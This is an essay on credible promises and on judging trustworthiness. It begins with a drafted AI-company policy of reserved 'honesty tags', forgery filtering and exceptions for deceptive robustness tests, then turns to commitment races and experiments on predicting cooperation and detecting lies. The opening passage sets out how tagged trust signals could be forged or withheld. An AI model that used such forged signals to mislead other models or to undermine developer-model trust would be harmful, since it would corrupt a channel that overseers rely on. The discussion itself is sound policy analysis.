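The draft relies mainly on a pair of reserved text markers, which it calls honesty tags. The company promises not to intentionally deceive a model with any statement placed between them. It uses the tags rarely, when a model might otherwise distrust something important, and tells its models that the absence of tags around a statement is no reason to distrust it. The company trains its models to understand what the tags mean and to tell them from similar strings.

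Only designated administrators may use the tags, and the company filters them out of text from users and internal tools. This filter is especially important because the tags are so rare. If the company makes 20 genuine tagged statements in a year and outsiders get 10 false ones past the filter, only two-thirds of tagged statements are true. With 2,000 genuine statements, the same 10 forgeries would hardly matter, but frequent use would give the company's own staff more chances to make a mistake.

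The company logs all authorized uses of the tags and any unauthorized ones it discovers. Every quarter, a compliance officer reviews these uses and publishes a report on whether the company followed its procedures. Employees may report violations without retaliation. Under the draft, the models' training data should also include, where practical, internal records such as logs, program code and staff conversations about the policy. The company must not remove evidence of its own violations from this data.

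This last rule gives a model some chance of learning that the company broke its word. A record that included a few embarrassing failures might also be more convincing than a perfect one, since a company faking its record would be tempted to leave them out. But a clever faker could add a few small failures to make the record more convincing.

The policy allows two exceptions to the rule about tagged statements. Training data from the outside world may contain the tags next to false statements, because models should be able to read what people say about the policy, including criticism. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements if those models must withstand any input and the company cannot filter out the tags, but it must first train them not to treat the tags as a sign of truth. Stating the exceptions in advance keeps the promise precise, as with the farmer's broken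 leg.

Untagged conversations raise a harder problem. Researchers learn a lot by placing models in fictional settings, and one of these could include a fictional company that promises to be honest. A model that had heard of such experiments could reasonably suspect that the real policy was part of one. Forethought therefore wants the company's ordinary models to know the policy well enough to recall it whenever they consider an offer. The company may still create versions that do not know the policy, but it promises not to make them deceptive offers of cooperation. An exception again covers models that must withstand any input. The company also keeps its deployed models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and the prompts from deceptive tests, so that it could later compensate a model that had suffered by accepting a fake offer.

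The weak point, as the draft acknowledges, is that developers select, in one way or another, everything their models have seen. The farmer's neighbor can ask around the district about her, but a model can consult only the records the company gave it or let it look up. If an honest company's models see a convincing record and a dishonest company's models see an equally convincing forgery, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of honesty. The quarterly reports have the same problem, because the model learns about them in the same way.

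Forethought answers that the record may be hard to forge. If companies adopt policies early, people will discuss them all over the internet, and advanced models may be able to tell real discussions from invented ones. Models may also think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake them. Suppose an honest company would produce a convincing record 90% of the time and a dishonest one would do so 30% of the time. A convincing record would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a model's confidence that the company is honest from 50% to 75%. Nobody has measured these percentages, and the second would rise if companies became better at producing realistic text. Outside critics with access to the company could make forgery harder if their reports reached the model unaltered.

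### Announcing too early or too rigidly

A declaration has to reach the predictor before he acts, and sometimes it also has to come before the other side makes one. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With simple numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

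If one driver convinces the other that she will go straight whatever he does, he does best by swerving, so she gets 4 and he gets 1. In the classic illustration, she does this by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. A declaration would work just as well if he believed it. But he has the same incentive, so each wants to commit first. Writers on decision theory call this a commitment race.

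Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit before hearing from the other, and two drivers who have not committed both swerve. Let *s* be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is worth 4(1 − *s*), since the drivers crash if both commit. Waiting is worth 3(1 − *s*) + *s*, since a driver who waits can still swerve. Committing is better when *s* is below one half. If everyone reasons this way, the population settles where half the drivers commit, and a quarter of their meetings end in a crash. Each driver then gets 2 on average, although each would get 3 if nobody committed.

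The race also rewards people for committing before they have thought carefully. The longer a negotiator studies the other side, the more likely it is to announce an extreme demand first. If she commits early to prevent this, she may choose a policy she would have rejected after more thought. Committing to an unfair demand is especially dangerous when the other side has committed to refusing such demands.

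Some people think capable agents will avoid the problem. They argue that an agent smart enough to predict others can work out which commitments are sensible before it looks at what anyone else has done. It can also decide in advance not to reward people who commit just to exploit it. Others answer that both sides can reason this way, so their intelligence doesn't settle which of them should yield. If one negotiator lowers her demand because the other has committed to refusing high ones, the other could equally have accepted a high demand because the first had committed to making it.

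Such worries were one reason Matolcsi weakened his promise. He agreed with a commenter that nobody should make very direct commitments about this kind of trade until people understand how to deal with blackmail. If a person is known to pay for the safety of simulated people, for instance, a blackmailer might create some in order to threaten them.

Forethought sees a similar danger for an AI company. If the company makes a firm promise and later regrets it, it must either follow a harmful policy or break a promise about honesty, which would damage the trust it was trying to build. A weak promise is also risky, because employees may treat it as permission to do anything it does not forbid. The draft would state how firmly the company holds to each part of the policy and what changing the revisable parts would require, but it leaves those details to whoever adopts it.

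The farmer could similarly declare at the village hall that she will return two days' work for two days' work at this year's harvest, and that she will announce before next spring whether the offer still stands. The promise is precise enough for her neighbor to plan around, and if the arrangement turns out badly, the farmer can end it next year without breaking her word.

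## How well people tell who will follow through

In the thought experiment, the driver in the desert is assumed to be able to read faces. Psychologists and economists have measured how well real people can do this by letting them talk, having them play a prisoner's dilemma once, and asking each to guess what the other will do. A player who cooperates gives up money she could have kept, just as the traveler does when he pays in town.

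### Half an hour of talk

Robert Frank, whose model of blushes and other signals appeared earlier, tested whether people can predict who will cooperate in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), written with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They put 99 students in groups of three strangers. Each group learned the rules of a game and then talked for 30 minutes, when they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each student then played once with each of the other two and predicted what both would do. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. A player therefore earned $1 more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

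The students' predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than chance, according to Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* But these economists dispute what "chance" should mean here. Frank's benchmark was a judge who predicts cooperation as often as the students did, but at random. Suppose that 75% of players cooperate and that a judge predicts cooperation 80% of the time. If she guesses at random, she is right in

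0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

of cases. Yet she could be right in 75% of cases by predicting cooperation every time. A judge who scores 10 points above "chance" has only matched this. By the stricter standard, Belot and colleagues say, Frank's students did no better than chance, and neither did those of the economist Jeannette Brosig, who repeated the experiment in 2002 and reported an accuracy 8 points above Frank's kind of benchmark.

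A judge can fail the stricter test and still know something about who will defect. In the example, a judge who is right 75% of the time must have predicted cooperation from 87% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors, a likelihood ratio of 1.44. Her predictions of defection are right only half the time, so they don't raise her score. But the players she predicts will defect are twice as likely to do so as the average player, which is useful to someone deciding whom to trust.

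The odds ratio measures this kind of knowledge. It is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the odds that she predicts it when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means she cannot tell cooperators from defectors. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) used it to compare six experiments in which students knew about the game before they talked. Three were their own, and the others were Frank's, Brosig's and one from 2012 by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt, in which 158 students talked in pairs for 10 minutes.

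| Experiment | Students | Talk before the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 |
| All six experiments pooled | 702 | | 2.19 |

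The 95% confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 3.57, so the students as a whole did better than guessing. But the six results differ more than sampling error would explain, so the average may not describe any particular setting well. Study 1, the one failure in the table, had the largest groups, which fits Frank's suggestion that people judge better when they have more of each other's attention. Study 3, the most successful, was also the least anonymous, and its players had more reason to think their choices would affect how others treated them later. The pooled odds ratio falls to 1.99 without Study 3.

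All these figures exclude players who announced that they would defect. Their partners believed them in every known case, so including them would have made the judges look more accurate. Including them would not have helped show how well a driver can tell whether a traveler will pay, because no traveler who wants a ride tells him that she won't.

### Would the driver stop?

An odds ratio combines what a judge learns from a good impression with what she learns from a bad one, so it differs from a likelihood ratio, which describes only one of them. If she is equally likely to misjudge a cooperator or a defector, the likelihood ratio of a good impression is the square root of the odds ratio. For the pooled odds ratio of 2.19, that is about 1.48, which means she judges 59.7% of each group correctly.

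The driver needed a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when half of all travelers were reliable. If he reads people as well as the average student in these experiments, a good impression raises his probability that the traveler will pay from 0.5 to 0.597. That is just below his threshold of 0.6, so he drives on. If he read people as well as Brosig's students, the probability would be 0.62 and he would stop. The two ends of the confidence interval for the pooled result give probabilities of 0.54 and 0.65.

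Judges who too readily consider people reliable do worse, and Sparks and colleagues found that students predicted cooperation too often. If the driver judged 60% of unreliable travelers to be reliable, the same odds ratio would give his favorable judgments a likelihood ratio of only 1.28. If he were stricter and judged only 30% of them to be reliable, the likelihood ratio would be 1.61, enough to make him stop, but he would leave behind slightly more than half of the reliable travelers.

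The driver's impression of a traveler can change his decision only if he starts out thinking that between about 50% and 69% of travelers are reliable. If he starts lower, a good impression cannot raise his estimate above the 0.6 he needs to stop. If he starts higher, he might as well stop for everyone, because a bad impression cannot bring his estimate below 0.6. The farmer's neighbor, who needs 0.9, would have to start at 0.86 or higher for a good impression to be enough.

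Gauthier's constrained maximizers would do even worse. Two of them would recognize each other 36% of the time, and each would be deceived by 40% of straightforward maximizers. Gauthier's condition requires the first figure to be more than twice the second.

### When nobody mentions a game

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) recruited 105 students for a study of small talk and put them in same-sex groups of three strangers, who chatted for 10 minutes in front of a camera. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep $3 or transfer it to another player, who would receive double. If both transferred they got $6 each, if both kept they got $3 each, and someone who kept while the other transferred got $9.

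Players cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66%. They then earned $1 for each correct guess about how the others had played. Manson and colleagues compared four kinds of judge with the number of correct guesses that Frank's kind of benchmark would give:

| Judge | Guesses | Correct by chance | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player guessing how another had treated her | 206 | 108.1 | 109 |
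| Player guessing how the other two had treated each other | 206 | 116.5 | 112 |
| Video viewer not told of the game beforehand | 409 | 210.4 | 228 |
| Video viewer told of the game beforehand | 411 | 206.6 | 213 |

The players who guessed how others had treated them did no better than chance. They were right 53% of the time and would have been right 66% of the time if they had always guessed "cooperate". Their good impressions had a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which would raise the driver's probability from 0.5 to 0.504. Viewers who watched the conversation without knowing its purpose did best, with a ratio of about 1.2, but this could be luck. Their accuracy came entirely from judging people of the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted.

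Two judges who watched the same video also agreed about a given decision no more often than they would by chance. If some people simply looked trustworthy, rightly or wrongly, the judges should have picked the same ones.

The experiment also tested four movements that a team led by the psychologist David DeSteno had linked to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching one hand with the other. In DeSteno's work, people who made these movements more often during a conversation later gave a stranger less money. People also expected less from a robot that made the same movements. Manson's assistants followed DeSteno's instructions to code every one of these movements in the videos. Players who made more of them were no more likely to defect, and judges were no more likely to suspect them.

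### Why the results differ

Frank's students knew about the game before they talked. Most had probably decided what to do by the end of the conversation, so their partners could look for signs of that intention. Manson's students had not yet heard of the game when they talked, so their partners could detect only a general disposition to cooperate, if it showed in a chat about majors and mutual friends. The forewarned groups were easier to read, even though defectors in those groups had a reason to hide their plans. This suggests that a present intention is easier to detect than a general disposition.

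Frank's students could also talk about the game itself, and Manson and colleagues argue that this turns the task into detecting liars instead of defectors. A player who says "I'll cooperate" gives her partner a specific statement to doubt. In the 2012 experiment by Reed and his colleagues, people who smiled more as they promised to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than people whose faces showed contempt.

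But people can be readable even when taken by surprise. DeSteno's players had no warning either, and those who had met face to face predicted each other better than those who had talked in a web chat. In a 1997 Japanese experiment with a neutral topic and no warning, only participants who were trusting in general predicted well.

The order of guessing and choosing may matter too. Reed's participants guessed first, whereas Manson's players chose whether to transfer the money or keep it before guessing what the other player had done. In Manson's study, 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice, and some players may have been justifying what they had just done. A driver who has already decided to leave someone in the desert might similarly justify it by judging her untrustworthy.

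Manson's judges also seem to have misread some of the people they judged. With the judges' own choices held constant, they expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire for callousness and manipulation. In an earlier analysis of the same games, the team had found that such people were more likely than others to defect against anyone who interrupted them often or had nothing in common with them. The researchers suspect that people with this trait tend to be charming. If so, judges who go by their impressions will sometimes favor people who merely seem trustworthy.

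### Strangers on a screen

Belot and colleagues used a Dutch television show with larger prizes. Two finalists each chose to share or grab a sum whose median was 1,683 euros, under the same rules as the final of *Golden Balls*. Of the 138 finalists in 69 episodes, 43% shared. The researchers showed recordings to 169 people, mostly students, and asked them to estimate the probability that each finalist would share, before and after the finalists spoke to each other. Viewers earned more for more accurate estimates.

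On average, the viewers rated sharers 7 percentage points more likely to share than grabbers. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is of little practical use. When the researchers converted each probability to a yes or no, the viewers were right 52% of the time, while always guessing "grab" would have been right 57% of the time. If the viewers were equally accurate for sharers and grabbers, 52% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.08.

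Seeing a person also made viewers more trusting in general. Their average estimate of the share of all finalists on the show who shared was 43%, which was correct, but when they judged the particular finalists they saw, their estimates averaged 52%. A driver with the same bias could know what share of travelers pay and still overestimate how likely each one he meets is to pay.

In an experiment at Chapman University, researchers filmed 94 students in the seconds before they chose to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. The game had at least two rounds, which gave players some reason to behave well at first, and 74.5% chose to split in the first round. The researchers then asked 422 people online to guess each player's choice. Some saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, some saw a photograph, and others saw only the word "male" or "female", or an identification number.

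Averaged over all four conditions, the raters correctly identified 59.8% of the players who split and 44.8% of those who did not. They therefore guessed "split" for 55.2% of the takers, so the likelihood ratio for that guess was again 1.08 (59.8/55.2). For first-round choices, the photographs and clips added no useful information beyond the player's sex. Raters did no better with clips than with photographs.

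*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found much the same with recordings of *Golden Balls* itself. Viewers had a limited ability to predict what contestants would do after talking. Algorithms did significantly better, so the recordings evidently contain useful signs that people overlook.

### What judges infer without reading anyone

Some of these signs, such as a player's sex, have little to do with faces. In the Chapman experiment, 86% of women and 61% of men split in the first round. Learning that a player was a woman would have raised the odds that she would split from 2.9 to 6.1, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. That ratio is higher than the one the face-to-face judges achieved after half an hour of conversation. On the Dutch show, women were almost 20 percentage points more likely to share than comparable men. Viewers knew women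 were more likely to share but estimated the difference at 8 points.

A predictor who relies on a person's sex sorts people into groups, like Neal's statistical predictor. A reliable man cannot show such a predictor that he is reliable, and an unreliable woman benefits from the prediction whatever she intends. The figures also may not apply to other games.

People can control whether they make a promise, and on the Dutch show promises were the best available sign of who would share. Of the finalists who volunteered a promise to share, 73% shared, compared with 28% of those who made no promise. These percentages imply that about 56% of sharers and 15% of grabbers had volunteered a promise, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, which would raise the driver's estimate from 0.5 to 0.79. Viewers gave these promises little weight, raising their odds by a factor of about 1.4 relative to finalists who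 had made none, while Belot and colleagues' estimate for the finalists' behavior implies a factor of about 8. Viewers also could not tell which volunteered promises were lies.

Sometimes the presenter asked a finalist outright whether he would share. All but one said yes, but only 26% of those who said yes went on to share. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's driver, who asks the traveler whether she will pay. His question prompts every unreliable traveler to say yes, and he can no longer find out who would have promised without being asked.

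Belot and colleagues think that asking has a compensating advantage, because a surprise question may catch a liar unprepared. They call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective. Viewers raised their average probability from 43% to 53% when a finalist's answer was true and lowered it from 56% to 52% when it was false. Both changes were in the right direction, but viewers had initially trusted the dishonest finalists more, so the changes mostly corrected that mistake and left the two groups almost level. Some of the change may also be a drift toward the middle, which the researchers found in the viewers' beliefs generally. Only about five finalists gave a true answer to the presenter's question, so the averages for the honest group rest on very few people.

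Past conduct helps more reliably. In the Chapman experiment, raters guessed second-round choices better once they knew what both players had done in the first round. A neighbor who has watched the farmer through ten harvests can probably predict him better than one who has only seen his honest-looking smile. Personal acquaintance may help too, but the evidence is thin. The few pairs of acquaintances in Brosig's study predicted each other perfectly, but acquaintances in study 1 by Sparks and colleagues were right 70% of the time, slightly below chance.

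### Telling lies from truth

Many more studies test only whether people can tell if a statement is true. Typically, one person lies or tells the truth as instructed, and observers judge which. In one early example, nurses watched either a pleasant or an unpleasant film and told an interviewer that it was pleasant. Observers then watched recordings of the interviews.

Belot and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij (2008), in which ordinary people told lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time on average. A meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found about the same figure. Single experiments ranged from 42% to 68%, and only about one study in ten found people at least 10 points above chance. If observers are right 54% of the time about both lies and truths, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. A verdict of "truthful" would raise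 the driver's estimate from 0.5 to 0.54, and the driver would still leave. People with relevant training, such as secret service agents, have done better in some tests.

These experiments may make people look better at lying than they are. Someone who lies because a researcher told her to has little to feel guilty about, so she may show fewer signs of lying than a traveler who is cheating the man about to save her life. The observers also usually don't know how many of the statements are false, and they aren't paid for being right.

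Machines may already be accurate enough to pass the driver's threshold. *Lie detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) compares people with a trained classifier on a set of true and false statements. The people were right 50% of the time and the classifier 67%. If the classifier is equally accurate on lies and truths, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise the driver's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. The classifier uses only written text, so a traveler's steady voice would not affect its verdict.

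The same project shows that people can form a judgment about someone without acting on it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues found that people were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying when they had no lie-detection tool, but made more accusations once one was available. A false accusation harms both the accuser and the accused socially. The driver accuses no one when he drives away, so he may find it easier to act on a slight suspicion.

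### Students with a dollar at stake

Frank's students could gain $1 per game by deceiving someone, and Manson's could gain $3. Such sums give players a reason to appear cooperative, which is why Sparks and colleagues chose announced games, but few people would practice deceiving someone for so little. The likelihood ratio of 1.48 therefore describes how well people detect defectors who have little to gain and half an hour to prepare. A traveler who will die if she fails to convince the driver has far more reason to perform well, and a professional swindler has had years of practice. The ratio could be much closer to 1 for either of them.

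Accuracy could also be higher when a life is at stake. A reliable traveler has as much reason to show that she is reliable as a liar has to hide that she isn't, while students who meant to cooperate may not have tried hard to show it. A traveler who lies for her life may also be more frightened than a student who lies for a dollar, and fear may be harder to hide. Viewers judged the Dutch finalists poorly when the finalists had hundreds of euros to gain, but the viewers were watching edited recordings and couldn't ask questions, so we can't tell whether the stakes or the format made the difference. An experiment could separate the two by offering some pairs a dollar and others a month's wages after the same conversation.

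Even the cooperators in these games may lack the disposition the driver is looking for. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just spent half an hour together at the same university may expect to meet again, whatever the experimenter says about anonymity. Some may have cooperated to protect their reputation on campus. Their partners could have predicted this correctly without detecting any disposition to keep a promise to someone they would never see again.

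The players also chose soon after they stopped talking, so they had little time to change their minds, whereas the traveler has the whole drive into town to reconsider paying her $100.

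## How a judge can expose a performance, and how many performers survive

The farmer's neighbor has a week to judge her, much longer than the few minutes the driver has to judge a traveler. He can write to people she has worked with, or lend her a tool and see whether she returns it. Checks like these take effort, and people skip them when they expect most strangers to be honest. The number of performers who survive therefore depends partly on how much effort checking takes.

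### When people stop checking

Robert Frank's theory of honest and dishonest people, which he developed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), accounts for this effort. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that Frank sees emotions as commitment devices. Guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when they would do better to let the matter go. Such emotions earn a person trust only if others can tell that she has them, and that can take some work.

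The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 6 for an exploiter and 0 for the victim. Let *h* be the share of genuine cooperators in the population. For a cost of 1, a cooperator can find out for certain who is genuine and deal with one of those people, which leaves her with 4 − 1 = 3. If she doesn't check, she meets a partner at random and expects 4*h*. She stops checking when

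4*h* > 3, that is, when *h* > 3/4.

Suppose only half the population is genuine. All the cooperators check, so performers can deal only with each other and get 2, while cooperators get 3. In the model, whichever kind earns more becomes more common, so the share of cooperators rises. Once more than three quarters of the population is genuine, nobody checks. A performer then gets 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + 4*h*, which is 2 more than a cooperator's 4*h*. Performers then become more common, and the population settles at three quarters genuine people and one quarter performers.

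If checking costs only 0.5, cooperators keep checking until 4*h* = 3.5, and the share of performers falls to 12.5%. In general, a cost of *c* leaves a share of *c*/4. Everyone earns 4 − *c* once the population has settled, so a lower cost leaves fewer performers, but each earns more. At a cost of 2 or more, a cooperator who checks earns no more than performers earn from each other, and cooperators lose the advantage that let them spread. Living Economics, an educational website, describes the opposite extreme, in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other and would die out.

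The calculation assumes that checking is reliable. If one performer in five passes the check and 65 people in 100 are genuine, 7 of the 35 performers pass along with the genuine people. A cooperator who checks then has a 90% chance of a genuine partner. Her expected payoff is about 2.6 after subtracting 1 for the check, the same as it would be without checking. She stops checking once 65% of people are genuine, instead of 75%, so more performers can survive.

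### The perfect mimic

The model also assumes that the signs of honesty are costly or hard to fake. If performers could copy every sign perfectly at no cost, a cooperator would learn nothing from a check and would not pay for one. Performers would then earn 2 more than cooperators at every value of *h*, until honest people disappeared or refused to deal with strangers. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) mentions a similar criticism of Frank's account of love, which is that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow.

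One reply is that love and related emotions seem to depend on parts of the nervous system outside conscious control, and that bringing them under control might have drawbacks. Hoffman and colleagues find this plausible, but say nobody has yet ruled out that people could learn to display love while still weighing their alternatives.

Another reply is that mimicry may be possible but not worthwhile. A performer who exploits a cooperator gets 6 where a genuine person would get 4, so she gains nothing if the act costs her more than 2 per deal. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) applies the same reasoning to evidence of past conduct. Employers rely on degree certificates even though someone who could never earn a degree may be able to forge one. This works as long as forging a certificate costs a cheat more than it brings, while a real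 graduate can produce hers easily.

### When both sides get better

Judges and performers can both become more skilled. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) argue that cooperation favors better liars. People who cooperate only with cooperators recognize simple cheats and refuse to help them, which gives an advantage to cheats who can hide what they are. A comparison of deception across primate species supports their predictions.

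Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, describe the contest with three quantities. *A* is the judge's skill at mindreading, *B*₁ is a genuine cooperator's skill at convincing him that she will cooperate, and *B*₂ is a performer's skill at doing the same. Genuine cooperators need to be persuasive too, because everyone claims to be cooperative. If *A* equals *B*₂, the two skills cancel out, and the judge does no better against a performer than if he guessed from the share of cooperators in the population. Judges can end up preferring performers only if *B*₂ is larger than both *A* and *B*₁.

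Myagkov and Orbell found this among 234 political science students, whom they tested in two sets. Each student first played five games with unknown partners, which showed how often the student cooperated. The students then sat facing each other and chose partners by appearance alone, since they could not make promises. In one round, they took turns choosing from those who were left. In the first set, 56% of the students who had never cooperated were among the early picks, compared with 19% of those who had cooperated at least three times. In the second set, the figures were 62% and 21%.

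An early pick therefore had a likelihood ratio of about one third, so a driver with these students' instincts would do better by stopping for the people he liked less. But only 27 students had cooperated three times or more, and they were playing for course credit. Judges in the face-to-face experiments described earlier did slightly better than guessing, perhaps because they had talked to the people they judged.

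The skills in this model are fixed, but computer simulations have let them evolve. Orbell, Morikawa and Allen (2002), in *The evolution of political intelligence*, studied which features of social games make natural selection favor manipulation and mindreading. Orbell, Morikawa and colleagues (2004), in *“Machiavellian” Intelligence as a Basis for the Evolution of Cooperative Dispositions*, then asked how such skills affect the disposition to cooperate. They found that selection for these skills could help cooperation spread, even in worlds that were initially unfavorable to it. Strong social skill, a strong disposition to cooperate and modest mistrust seemed to be the best combination for such worlds. This resembles Frank's settled population, where cooperators do well as long as some of them still check.

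### Conduct that nobody expected to matter

A judge can look for things the agent did when she had no reason to think anyone would use them as evidence. Gambetta and Przepiorka tested this with 215 Oxford students, who each divided £8 with a stranger and could keep either £7 or £4.50. Most did not know that a second game would follow.

In the second game, one player could keep £3 or trust a partner with a larger sum. If the partner returned her share, she got £5 and he got £6. If he kept her share, she got £1 and he got £10. She gained on average by trusting him if he was more than 50% likely to return her share.

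Across the whole experiment, 80% of the students who had made the generous division returned the money, compared with 28% of the others. About 40% of all the students returned it, so generosity had a likelihood ratio of about 6, which would raise the driver's probability from 0.5 to 0.86. But a judge who trusted only the generous students would have turned away more than half of those who would have returned the money.

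An agent can defeat this test by inventing the evidence. Some students could say how they had divided the £8, truthfully or not, before their partners decided whether to trust them. Among those who had given only £1, 60% claimed to have been generous, and 18 of the 23 liars then pocketed the money. The judge therefore needs proof both that the act took place and that the agent did not expect it to help her. Students who themselves pocketed money when trusted seemed to understand this best. Of these, 63% trusted a partner whose generosity was both certain and unplanned, while 41% trusted a partner who merely claimed to have been generous, although chance could explain the difference.

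A performer can also behave well everywhere, in case somebody is watching. *Why humans might help strangers* suggests that natural selection could make people act as though observed most of the time, if others might see them and a reputation for being unhelpful would harm them more than helping would. A judge who watches such a person in secret will see nothing bad. She will keep her promises as long as she thinks others might find out, so a neighbor with many friends in the district can safely deal with her. The driver has less reason to trust her, because she may decide at the cash machine that nobody she knows will ever hear of him.

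### A small stake before a large one

The farmer's neighbor could ask her for half a day's work before he gives up his own harvest time. This would rule out anyone who never gives up anything for others, but a performer who looks ahead would gladly do the work.

Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment shows why. In one version, students knew from the start that their partners might learn how they had divided the £8. Being generous cost them £2.50. A student who planned to keep the money would gain £8 if his partner trusted him, so faking generosity was worthwhile if it gave him more than a 31% chance (2.5/8) of being trusted. A student who planned to return the money would gain only £4, so he needed a 63% chance. The announced test therefore gave performers a stronger financial reason to be generous than it gave honest students.

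Some students who knew what was coming acted on that knowledge. The share of students who were generous and then pocketed the money was 3% when they did not know and 11% when they did. Among generous students, about 85% of those who did not know returned the money, compared with about two thirds of those who did, although the link between generosity and honesty could have weakened by chance.

Making the test more demanding doesn't solve the problem. A performer who wins the neighbor's help and gives nothing back gets 10 instead of the 5 she would earn alone, so she gains 5. A genuine farmer gains 3. If the neighbor asked for work that reduced a farmer's payoff by 4, he would deter a genuine farmer who cared only about crops and still attract the performer.

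An early sacrifice can separate genuine people from performers only if something besides the later reward makes it easier for the genuine people. In the model of *Cooperating to show that you care*, one person can give something up to help another, who then decides whether to trust her. The model has an equilibrium in which those who help always honor trust and those who don't help would always betray it. Helping reveals that the helper has a stake in the other person's welfare, so part of what she gives comes back to her.

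In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, the relevant trait is patience. Patient people are more willing both to contribute to a joint project at the start and to repay trust later. The contribution earns trust because the person gives something up to make it, and it would do so even if it benefited nobody. It must also be a good guide to whether the person will repay trust later. The neighbor will therefore learn more from a small test that resembles the harvest, such as helping the farmer for a morning and seeing whether she helps him the week after.

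Even an agent who passes a small test honestly may fail a large one. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants on *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake. A neighbor can raise the stakes gradually to find the point at which the farmer is no longer willing to cooperate, but a patient performer will pass all the smaller tests and cheat the neighbor on the last one.

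### Cases the declaration left out

The farmer's declaration may say only that she returns two days' work for two days' work. Her neighbor could ask what she will do if he falls ill after one day, or if the buyer of her farm offers her extra money to leave before his harvest. If she has thought the policy through, she can work out an answer from her reasons for holding it. Someone who has only memorized the words must improvise, and her answers may contradict each other.

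The best questions are ones where a sensible person wouldn't give the most loyal-sounding answer. A performer may promise to come even if her child is in the hospital, because she thinks this will please the judge. A genuine farmer is more likely to admit she wouldn't come and suggest someone who could take her place.

A performer who understands honest people can imagine their answers and give the same ones. She loses nothing by doing this, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 for a skilled performer. The questions are still useful because they limit the excuses she can offer later. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes groups that are unsure of their members' loyalty and may demand a sacrifice as proof, even from people with good excuses. If the neighbor and the farmer agree beforehand on what counts as an excuse, he needn't be so strict.

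### A long record

People behave fairly consistently across situations. According to *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, experiments suggest that people have a stable "cooperative phenotype", so what someone does in one cooperative game helps predict what she will do in another. People who give to charity also often cooperate more in later games, and others trust them more.

Among Myagkov and Orbell's students, a record of past play predicted cooperation much better than judges' impressions did. In the first set, students who had cooperated in at least three of the five opening games cooperated in 22 of 26 later games (85%), while those who had never cooperated did so in 16 of 185 (9%). The judges who preferred the students who had never cooperated had not seen these records. Nobody in the opening games knew whom they were playing, so the students had no reputation to build.

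Most real records lack this advantage. A farmer who plans to retire after her tenth harvest may help her neighbors nine times because she will need them again. Until she leaves, her record is the same as that of a farmer who would help in any case. Her neighbors will learn more from occasions when she had nothing further to gain, such as how she treated people before she moved away from her last district. A performer can pass this check too if she is willing to give up what she could have taken at every parting.

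### Stopping to count the cost

Hoffman and colleagues introduce a different kind of sign with the example of two coworkers who are asked to proofread a paper. One says yes at once, and the other first asks how many pages it has. The second may well agree to help, but her question suggests that she would refuse if the paper were long. In 1971 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers had described someone who makes up for a misdeed out of purely selfish calculation. He thought others should distrust such a person, because the same "calculating spirit" might lead him to cheat when cheating looked safer.

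Hoffman and colleagues turned this idea into the envelope game. In each round, a player receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect. The temptation is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. She chooses whether to open the envelope, then cooperates or defects. Her partner sees both decisions and either stays or ends the relationship. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

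She gets *a* in each round when she cooperates, and *c*ₗ or *c*ₕ when she defects, depending on whether the temptation is low or high. Suppose that *a* is 1, *c*ₗ is 2 and *c*ₕ is 30, and that *p* and *w* are both 0.9. A relationship in which she always cooperates lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Her total payoffs depend on what makes her partner leave:

| Her strategy | He leaves if she looks | He leaves if she defects |
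|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate | 10 | 10 |
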